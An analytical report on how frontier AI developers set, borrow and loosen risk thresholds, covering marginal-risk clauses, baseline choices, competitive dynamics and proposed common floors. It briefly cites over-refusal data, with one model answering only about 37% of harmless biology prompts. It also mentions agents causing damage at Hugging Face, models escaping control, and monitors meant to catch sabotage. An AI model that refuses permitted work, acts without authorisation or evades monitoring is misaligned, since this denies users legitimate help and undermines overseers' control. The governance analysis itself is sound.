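The clearest case for tightening a borrowed threshold is an open-weight release. Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as having crossed a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, but they don't say how much lower. A developer could work that out using the calculation in the invented example, but only if it could estimate the exposure factor.

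They also point out that a society's defences affect how much risk it can absorb. Some countries may require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, while others may not. A company that hosts its model can limit where it offers the service, though some users will get round the limits. A company that publishes its model's weights can't choose which countries they reach, so it shouldn't base its threshold on the best-defended ones.

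Releasing a model in stages lets developers learn more before they commit themselves. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, a Chinese developer that co-wrote their framework, released GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave Z.AI time to find problems, but the controls used in the early stages no longer applied once the weights were public. A competitor that copied only the first stage's threshold would be using a rule meant for vetted access.

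Open weights may be less dangerous than these arguments suggest. Defenders can download them too, and adapt them to find and fix flaws in their own systems without depending on a few companies. Anterola and colleagues left this benefit out of their calculation, so they may have overstated the added harm. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that nobody has seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though it warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is some evidence of safety, but it comes from earlier models, and a developer is deciding about a new one. Open weights probably also help defenders more against some dangers than others. A software company can sometimes patch a flaw within days, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

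### When a threshold is too strict, or measures the wrong thing

A threshold set for the general public can stop qualified people from doing useful work. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) describes 542 biology prompts in three groups. SecureBio thinks that models should restrict the most dangerous topics, that verified researchers should have access to a middle group of potentially risky topics, and that everyone should be able to get help with the rest. A company that serves only verified researchers but copies a rule meant for the public would refuse to help them with the middle group.

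Rules for public deployments can also be too strict for the people who use them. In SecureBio's tests, one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the harmless prompts until early November 2026, when the figure jumped to 57%. A developer that copies a competitor's safeguards should therefore check how much legitimate work they block and when the competitor last changed them.

Vetting customers doesn't justify raising every threshold. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have programmes that vet users for access to advanced capabilities. The people who pass are more likely to be experts, who can make better use of advanced help. For a research tool for vetted users, a threshold based on help to novices may be too strict about textbook virology and too lax about designing something new. OpenAI's Critical level, which covers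 help to experts, would be a better starting point than its High level.

Specialised biological models need a different kind of test. Anterola and colleagues distinguish language models, which mainly make information easier to get, from biological design tools such as AlphaFold2 and ProteinMPNN, which predict the structure of proteins or design new ones. A design tool may be unable to answer any written questions about virology, so it would pass a test made for chatbots even if it gave experts a lot of dangerous help.

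The developer of such a tool could still use a competitor's account of the harm it wants to prevent, but it would need to measure design ability directly. Anthropic did something like this when it asked Mythos Preview to predict how biological sequences would function and to design new ones. The model beat at least three-quarters of the human participants, and Anthropic treated this as an early sign of ability but not as proof of danger. The developer of a specialised tool could run a similar test, comparing experts who use the new tool with experts who use the best existing design tools.

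## Should a developer loosen its threshold when its peers are looser?

A developer may choose a threshold that suits its own model and users, then see a competitor release an equally dangerous model with weaker protection. Several companies include a marginal-risk clause in their frameworks for this situation, which lets the developer consider the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides how to treat its own. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found explicit or implicit provisions of this kind in at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025.

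### What the clauses allow

| Developer and version | Trigger | What the developer may relax | What it must disclose | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Safeguards against that kind of danger | The change, and information showing that OpenAI is still more protective than the competitor | The capability threshold; protection above the competitor's; no meaningful rise in overall risk |
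| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 (since replaced) | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures, and so poses a serious risk to the world | The safeguards that the threshold requires | The overall risk from AI systems, including Anthropic's | The capability threshold, but no minimum level of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | The model's abilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security | The recommended level of security | Nothing specified in the clause | No minimum specified in the clause |
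| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophic scenario could happen without "this particular model" | Whether the model counts as critical at all | Nothing specified in the clause | The list of scenarios |

Google DeepMind and Meta may have changed their wording since Williams and colleagues compared it. OpenAI was still applying its framework in September 2026, when it rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy with one that no longer promises to pause regardless of what competitors do. The latest version, 3.4 from July 2026, has an appendix of "Commitments Related to Competitors".

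Anthropic had already widened its exception before that rewrite. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and required consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could apply when a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also promised to press the US government to reduce the overall risk.

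OpenAI's clause affects only the safeguards. A model that reaches High still counts as High, so outsiders can see that OpenAI considers it dangerous and ask how it is protected. Under Meta's definition, a competitor's model can prevent Meta's from reaching the threshold. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither is essential to it, so under a literal reading neither would reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

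OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using its clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including public evidence of how other companies protect their models. That part of the framework doesn't include the special conditions on relaxing safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but may redact or summarise it.

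### Why a careful developer might relax

The case for loosening a threshold is strongest when a competitor has published the weights of a dangerous model. Suppose a careful developer's safeguards stop 100 attackers, but 95 of them download the competitor's model and do as much harm with it. The safeguards then prevent a twentieth of the harm they would have prevented if that model didn't exist.

The safeguards still cost as much as before. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring its models during research took roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitored. Safeguards on public products also block some legitimate work. A developer could spend the same money on something that protects more people, such as helping software companies fix the flaws that attackers exploit.

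A similar argument applies to protecting model weights from theft. A thief who wants a particular ability needs only one model that has it, so a company that guards its weights well may achieve little if a competitor guards an equivalent model badly. In its framework, Google DeepMind similarly describes some protections as effective only if all relevant organisations provide them.

A careful company could also lose influence through its restraint. If customers and researchers leave for a less careful competitor, that competitor may build the most capable models and have more say over what governments and other companies consider normal. GovAI explains that this was Anthropic's main argument for its 2026 revision.

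*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring added risk for most dangers that existed before AI, such as cyber attack, because the world already bears part of the risk. It says developers should express the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### What the developer would have to prove

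To use this argument, a developer must show that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's protections are weaker, and that lowering its own protections wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues expect developers to struggle with all three. A competitor may exaggerate what its model can do or keep some of its safeguards secret, and either would make loosening look safer than it is. If a developer had an 80% chance of being right on each point, and its errors were independent, it would have about a 51% chance of being right on all three.

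The company making these judgements can also save money and release sooner if it decides in favour of loosening its threshold. OpenAI sets itself a demanding standard of proof but decides for itself whether it has met that standard.

Even if the developer is right about both models, attackers may not switch to the riskier one. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers would have to know about the riskier model, be able to move to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two assumptions questionable and the last unlikely. A terrorist may use the best-known chatbot rather than the least protected one. Someone who can use a website may not be able to run a large open-weight model. An attacker may also be able to do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone.

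Some harms don't depend on what attackers can get elsewhere. Bad medical advice from one company's chatbot doesn't become less harmful because another company's chatbot gives bad advice too. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to about 2%. OpenAI's agents would have done just as much damage at Hugging Face if a competitor had contained its own agents equally badly. A marginal-risk clause is therefore a poor reason to relax protection against accidents or unauthorised actions.

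Marginal risk can also make each member of a reckless group look almost harmless. In a discussion of the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, one participant reasons that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. Another disagrees, giving the example of three developers with independent chances of 80%. If 80% is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, two developers create a 96% risk and the third raises it to 99.2%. Because the other two would probably cause a catastrophe anyway, each developer can truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points, and the three claims add up to just 9.6 points of the 99.2% total.

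### The ratchet

Small increases can also build up as companies respond to one another. Suppose five developers in turn each accept 20% more risk than the last, starting from an original level of 1:

| Developer | Accepted risk |
|---|---|
| First | 1.20 |
| Second | 1.44 |
| Third | 1.73 |
| Fourth | 2.07 |
| Fifth | 2.49 |

If five developers loosen their thresholds in turn, with the first accepting 20% more risk than the original level and each of the others 20% more than the one before, the fifth accepts about 2.5 times the original level (1.2⁵). Counting the original level as one unit of risk, and assuming the risks add up, the five together pose 8.9 units instead of 5. A second round of the same steps would take the last developer to 6.2 times the original level.

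The Frontier Model Forum warned about this "risk creep." *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make overall risk grow exponentially. It especially objects to developers justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous release.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor would stop this particular ratchet, because it rules out accepting 20% more risk than the competitor does. If every developer made and kept the same promise, none could respond to a looser competitor by becoming the loosest. But they could all become nearly as loose as the loosest developer. If a reckless competitor accepted ten times OpenAI's normal level of risk, OpenAI could accept nine times that level and still be more protective. Only its other condition, that overall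 risk must not "meaningfully" increase, would prevent this, and OpenAI gives no figure for what counts as meaningful.

A developer's expectations can start the same process before anyone has broken a rule. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. Anthropic's 2025 clause was open to this problem because it applied even when a competitor was only "on track" to pass a threshold. Two companies with such a clause could both lower their safeguards because each predicted that the other was about to cross the threshold.

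### Fixed and moving baselines

Whether a developer notices the ratchet depends on the baseline it compares its model with. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) separate a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

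The choice makes a large difference over several releases. In this invented example, 2% of untrained people complete a dangerous task without AI, and developers act if a model adds more than five percentage points:

| Model | People who succeed with it | Added over the fixed baseline | Added over the best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 8% | 6 points | 3 points |
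| Third | 11% | 9 points | 3 points |
| Fourth | 14% | 12 points | 3 points |

Developers have to act from the second model onwards under the fixed baseline, but never under the moving one, even though people have become seven times as likely to succeed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares this to a frog that doesn't notice its water heating up, because the absolute risk rises undetected.

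Developers can set a fixed baseline by using past evidence to estimate the risk without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models from historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates how much the models add. It notes that loss of control has no such baseline, since AI can't escape human control in a world without AI.

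Once every leading model exceeds the limit, comparing a new model with a fixed baseline doesn't show how much harm withholding it would prevent. To estimate that, the developer needs to compare it with models people can already use.

OpenAI uses both a fixed and a moving baseline. It measures how much its models help with biology relative to the tools available in 2021, but considers competitors' deployments when deciding whether its safeguards are sufficient. This is sensible if OpenAI publishes both results, because readers can then see the total increase since 2021 as well as the most recent one. Amazon uses a moving baseline for the threshold itself, so a model it would have classified as dangerous can become acceptable after a competitor's release, even though Amazon's policy hasn't changed.

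Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A developer could act on the last recommendation by setting a limit on total uplift over the fixed baseline and, once that limit is passed, no longer using competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards.

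### Strict and loose as a two-player game

Two developers that would both prefer a strict industry may end up in a loose one. The table shows one developer's payoff for each combination of choices, and the competitor's payoffs mirror it. Higher payoffs are better for the developer, taking into account revenue, reputation and the harm it wants to avoid.

| | Competitor is strict | Competitor is loose |
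|---|---|---|
| Developer is strict | 4 | 0 |
| Developer is loose | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If being loose against a strict competitor pays 3, the developer does best by matching the competitor. Strictness pays 4 rather than 3 if the competitor is strict, and looseness pays 2 rather than 0 if it isn't. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each company stays strict if it is sufficiently sure that the other will. If *q* is the chance that the competitor is strict, the developer should be strict when:

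4*q* > 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so *q* > 2/3

A developer that is only 60% sure of its competitor would therefore loosen, even though both companies want the strict outcome.

If the payoff for being loose against a strict competitor is 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A developer does better by being loose whether its competitor is strict (5 against 4) or loose (2 against 0), so both developers loosen and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by staying strict. Reassuring a developer that its competitor will be strict doesn't help, because it still does better by being loose.

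Which game developers are in depends on whether the reward for loosening alone is above or below 4. Four kinds of fact bear on this:

- How many customers would switch to a looser company, and how much sooner it could release.
- How much of the resulting harm would fall on that company, through lawsuits, lost trust or attacks on its own systems.
- Whether strictness brings in business. Williams and colleagues suggest that a reputation for safety may attract customers, partners and staff.
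- How soon the competitor would notice and respond.

Developers face this choice repeatedly, so the speed of the response matters. Suppose the reward is 5, but the competitor responds by staying loose from then on. The developer gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round, so staying strict is still worthwhile if each round matters to it at least a third as much as the one before. A developer could use a marginal-risk clause to support strictness by warning competitors that it will respond if they loosen. But the warning can backfire if a company mistakenly concludes that its competitor has loosened. It also won't deter a company that expects a few months' lead to become permanent, for instance through automated AI research, because later rounds would hardly matter to that company.

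OpenAI's description of its own position resembles the assurance game. According to the Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wrote on 30 November 2026 that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It said that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September had hurt its competitive position, and that shared standards would keep cautious laboratories from being at a disadvantage. OpenAI has an interest in presenting itself as a company that would be strict if others were. Its pause also provides evidence about what a strict company loses, but little about what a loose one gains. Data on customers who changed supplier because of safeguards or delays would be more useful.

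Developers mainly need ways to verify one another's conduct if the reward is below 4, but they need an agreement or a law that changes the payoffs if it is above 4. The game also leaves out the people an attack would harm, so a result that suits both companies could still be unacceptable to everyone else.

### When relaxing a safeguard could be defended

A developer should keep its capability threshold where it is and consider relaxing only particular safeguards. If it raises the threshold instead, its model no longer counts as dangerous, and nothing prompts the developer to restore protection when its peers improve their safeguards. The developer should meet four conditions before relaxing even one safeguard.

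1. **Verified availability.** Someone who doesn't profit from the decision should confirm that attackers can already get the competitor's model without effective safeguards. This is easiest with open weights, which anyone can download and test. A competitor that hosts its model could add a filter the next day.
2. **Equal capability.** The competitor's model should do at least as well at the dangerous task under the same test conditions, with equal effort to draw out both models' abilities. The developer should also check whether attackers could do more by combining the two.
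3. **Public notice.** The developer should announce what it is relaxing, which baseline it used and what evidence it has, and set a date for reviewing the decision. OpenAI's clause already requires an acknowledgement and supporting information, though not an end date.
4. **Useful safeguards stay.** The developer should keep every safeguard that still prevents substantial harm for its cost. If 40 of every 100 attackers whom a filter stops wouldn't switch to the competitor's model, the filter is still worth a great deal. Protections against accidents and unauthorised actions should stay in full.

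Few cases are likely to meet all four. The most plausible is one where a developer wants to relax a single misuse filter because an open-weight model at least as capable as its own has been freely available for months.

### Has anyone used a clause?

As of early December 2026, no developer is publicly known to have invoked its marginal-risk clause. OpenAI, whose clause is the most detailed, instead described in November pausing internal training and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

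The lack of a public case is better evidence that OpenAI hasn't used its clause than that the others haven't used theirs, because OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment it made under the clause. In an ordinary assessment, Meta could decide that a model isn't uniquely dangerous, or Amazon could compare its model with a competitor's latest release. Outsiders would find out only if the company published the baseline it had used.

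## Should developers accept a common threshold?

A developer that knows its competitors can't fall below a certain level of caution has less reason to loosen its own safeguards. This is the main argument for a common floor, a minimum threshold that several developers accept and measure the same way. Anterola and colleagues add that companies can now claim to meet similar commitments while using tests that nobody can compare, so competitors may not know whose safeguards are looser.

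In 2026, Anterola and colleagues set out two minimum requirements that a tester could apply now. OpenAI proposed a common measure but no limit, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned an organisation that would write standards later.

### A cyber floor based on one completed attack

The cyber floor uses The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Anterola and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps:

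1. Before testing, the developer fixes the number of runs, the harness and a budget of 100 million tokens.
2. It counts the runs in which the model completes the whole attack.
3. It calculates an exact confidence interval for the model's success rate.
4. If the lower end of the interval is above zero, the developer must strengthen its safeguards.

They preferred this to a cut-off such as a 5% success rate because no model released before 2026 had completed the attack, and a change from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding is harder to dispute than a particular percentage.

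The floor would have required both OpenAI and Anthropic to act in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview each completed the attack in some of their runs. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High, added safeguards and started a vetted-access programme. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it required no response to Mythos Preview, even though that model did better on the test.

Anterola and colleagues added the confidence interval so that a single noisy result wouldn't decide the matter, but it has no effect. With no successes, the lower end is exactly zero. With one success in ten runs, it is the rate *p* at which a model would succeed at least once 2.5% of the time:

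1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.0025

That is 0.25%. One success puts the rate above zero however many runs the developer does, so the rule amounts to "at least one completed attack".

The number of runs therefore matters a great deal:

| Model's true success rate | Chance of triggering the floor in 10 runs | In 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99% |

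With ten runs, the rule has an even chance of catching a model that completes 6.7% of its attacks. With 50 runs, it has an even chance of catching one that completes 1.4%. Anterola and colleagues wanted to avoid defending a percentage, but whoever chooses the number of runs is in effect choosing a percentage. A developer that chose its own number would have a reason to do as few runs as possible, so a common floor should set the same number for everyone.

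Requiring two completed attacks would protect against a fluke, but it would also miss more models that can complete the attack. A ten-run test would miss a model with a 20% success rate 38% of the time, compared with 11% under the one-success rule. It would be better to keep the one-success rule and have someone read the record of the successful run. A single success shows that the model can complete the attack, unless the test was faulty, as when a misconfigured router helped models through AISI's Zero Energy network. The person reading the record should be able to tell whether a fault like this helped the model.

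The leading models have passed this floor. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy, which is harder than The Last Ones, in every completed run, so its developer would learn nothing from the easier test. The floor could still matter for companies with weaker models, especially those that publish their weights. For stronger models, Anterola and colleagues propose two higher levels, one for finding and exploiting flaws in real software and another for breaking into hardened targets without human help. They don't give a trigger for either level, although they report that AI agents have already found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software.

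Signatories would also have to agree on what to do when a model triggers the floor. Otherwise, one company might vet its customers while another adds a filter, and both could call this "enhanced safeguards". Anterola and colleagues want auditors to measure how often people get past identity checks, monitoring and refusals. They say the floor can be verified now but not yet enforced, because no existing body can compel companies to provide that evidence for a shared floor.

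### An AI-research floor based on the pace of progress

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that a model crosses if it causes AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They measure this as follows:

1. Score the company's leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.
2. Fit a trend to the company's older scores, from either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone, and keep it fixed. If the trend moved with each new model, a steady acceleration would never stand out.
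3. Compare the newest model with the company's most recent leading model that is at least three months older.
4. Divide the gain in points by the time between the two models, then divide the result by the trend.

In symbols, a model crosses the threshold if:

(*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁) ≥ 5*r*₀

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are the older and newer models' scores, *t*₁ and *t*₂ are their release dates, and *r*₀ is the trend.

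Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gained another 16 in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which is 2.66 times as fast (357/134). To cross the floor, they would have had to gain about 30 points in those 134 days. The result is approximate because Anterola and colleagues took the scores from a PDF and based the trend on two models.

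The threshold "five times for three months" was chosen because it seemed compatible with all three leading companies' thresholds. Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace of progress, which produces 12 months of extra progress over a year, (2 − 1) × 12. OpenAI's is a fivefold pace for "several months", which produces the same amount if "several months" means three, (5 − 1) × 3. Google DeepMind's wording fits either threshold.

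The two thresholds give the same total only in those two cases. A company that progressed four times as fast as before for a year would gain three years of extra progress without crossing the floor. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its own threshold, so a competitor that replaced Anthropic's rule with this floor could be much slower to act. A floor on total extra progress, such as 12 months within any one year, would catch both a short burst and a long acceleration. By that measure, Anthropic had gained about seven months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

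Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their rule detects faster progress only once a model has been scored, when the company can already use that model to build the next one. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, so auditors might need to know when the model was first ready for internal use. And the acceleration might come mostly from extra computing power rather than automation. They think such acceleration could still justify more safety measures, because faster progress makes other dangers grow faster too.

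Developers don't yet have a common minimum threshold for biological risk that anyone could apply, even though their wording is already similar. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its threshold for helping people who have basic training. Anterola and colleagues would instead ask experts how much a model helps at the practical stages of an attack, then run simulations based on the answers. A model could, for example, pass the threshold if it doubled the attacker's chance of success in at least a tenth of the simulations. Nobody has yet collected the expert estimates this would require.

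### A limit based on perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it hasn't seen before. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *n* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Its perplexity would be 2 (*e* to the power of 0.69), as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

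OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026 by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports scores that AI companies usually keep secret. Pachocki tested OpenAI's models on part of the company's internal code that it had kept out of their training. The middle column below converts his scores into a typical probability, assuming he used natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw, or expects to see |
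|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. His example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out. He thinks this is urgent because, as soon as 2027, AI could produce many rapid advances in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data. He doesn't expect monitoring to improve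 fast enough to keep up.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed this on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they proposed two principles: the industry should limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, and developers should demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each successive threshold. They want the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the models. Perplexity fits the second principle better than the first, since a score of 0.7 doesn't measure how a model compares with a person.

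Pachocki set no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. OpenAI hasn't supplied these details, but a complete rule might, to take an invented example, forbid training a model below 0.70 on the metric until a monitor catches 95% of planted sabotage attempts in tests by an outside evaluator. A developer that signed up now would be agreeing to terms that someone else would set later.

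Unlike a compute threshold, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods as well as increases in compute. Pachocki expects it to stay informative as models outgrow successive benchmarks. A company can measure it on a newly pretrained model, before anyone has worked out what the model can do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls it a natural metric to track and hopes other companies will publish theirs.

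Pachocki admits that companies train and test on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Mowshowitz adds that they also use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models predict the same file equally well, and their −ln *p*ᵢ values each sum to 800. If one company's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,050, their models score 0.80 and 0.76. That gap is as large as the one between 0.80 and the score of the model that produced OpenAI's mathematical results. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve the tokenizer problem.

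It is harder to use the same test text for every company. Competitors can't run OpenAI's test because it uses OpenAI's private code, and if OpenAI published the code, developers could train later models on it. An outside evaluator could keep a secret set of texts and test every company's models on it, though a model trained on similar text would still have an advantage.

**Gains from reasoning.** Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. A company that reached an agreed limit could stop improving its pretraining and keep making its models more capable in other ways. The "other measurements"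 in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover these gains, but he doesn't name them.

Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is impossible to predict. Pachocki expects that as models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger gains in intelligence. He and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both say it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. No one has found that danger starts at 0.70, so a limit there would be a precaution based on extrapolation.

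No other developer appears to have accepted Pachocki's proposal for a perplexity limit by early December. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that neither Pachocki nor TechCrunch described another company agreeing. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief said different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers said a low score doesn't prove accuracy. Alexandr Wang of Meta called for urgent progress on safety at about the same time, but Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* doesn't mention him supporting a perplexity limit.

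Anthropic proposed a different kind of common rule on 30 November. According to *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Amodei wants a mandatory waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. A waiting period avoids comparing perplexity scores, but somebody would still have to decide which models count as significantly more capable and check how companies use them internally.

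Competitors could help by publishing their own scores, even if these aren't yet comparable. No other laboratory's figures are available, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a limit would first restrict OpenAI or one of its rivals. The proposal would be more convincing if it restricted OpenAI first.

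### A standards body without a standard

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US government-backed standards body for frontier AI. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing such a body before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed three days after his call that it was working on one with the other two companies.

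The plan then changed to a body without government oversight, which the companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. FINRA, by contrast, answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that the White House had told the companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved.

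*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described the body as still planned on 28 September. We can't tell from the September reports whether the companies had formed it by December, so a developer should ask for its founding documents before treating it as an existing regulator.

Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Asianet Newsable lists its planned tasks, which are to:

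- support outside organisations that test models before release;
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents;
- define how companies' voluntary commitments should work in practice;
- set the qualifications that independent auditors need.

These tasks don't include setting a capability threshold, although SAFA might end up setting one when it defines what the commitments mean. A developer that joined at the start would be accepting SAFA's authority to make rules before seeing them.

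The people who run SAFA would therefore matter a great deal. The possible scientific advisers reportedly include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the US government's AI testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but an OpenAI competitor could reasonably ask Christiano to stay out of decisions about OpenAI's models.

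Leading AI companies also made a general promise about standards in a voluntary accord they signed at the White House on 29 September. Mowshowitz reports that Altman says the signatories agreed to establish standards and best practices to make their systems safer, and that he thinks a discussion of perplexity could help them do so. A promise to write standards doesn't commit anyone to a particular threshold. Two months later there were still no new laws or real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article.

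### Are the leading companies forming a cartel?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Ya Libnan reports that he argued large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many small companies that build custom models can't.

Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. Whatever the courts decide, an agreement to hold back products could hurt customers even if it did not harm small competitors.

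Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects any industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat reports that Meta wants each company to be responsible for the safety of its own products. Everyone else would then bear the harm from a careless company's model, which is the problem a common minimum threshold should solve.

AI safety advocates reply to Sacks that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. This is a good reason not to exempt small companies, but it doesn't answer his point about cost. A $5 million yearly audit would take 0.05% of annual revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, and 25% at one that earns $20 million.

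Sacks's objection applies much less to a floor based on capability. Ten runs of a test like Zero Energy would cost about $1,700 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. A small company whose model never completed the attack would pay nothing more under the cyber floor. Companies would need the expensive safeguards only once a model showed a dangerous ability, and that danger doesn't depend on the company's size. His objection is stronger against yearly audits and embedded evaluators, if companies must pay for them regardless of what their models can do. It also applies to SAFA's plan to set auditors' qualifications, because strict requirements could leave companies with only a few expensive firms to choose from.

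### What to demand before signing

A developer that did not help draft a common rule should first ask for published reasons for every number in it. Anterola and colleagues explain how they arrived at "five times for three months", so readers can find the gap in their reasoning. If OpenAI proposes a perplexity limit, it should explain why it chose 0.70 over, say, 0.74, and what would persuade it to change the number.

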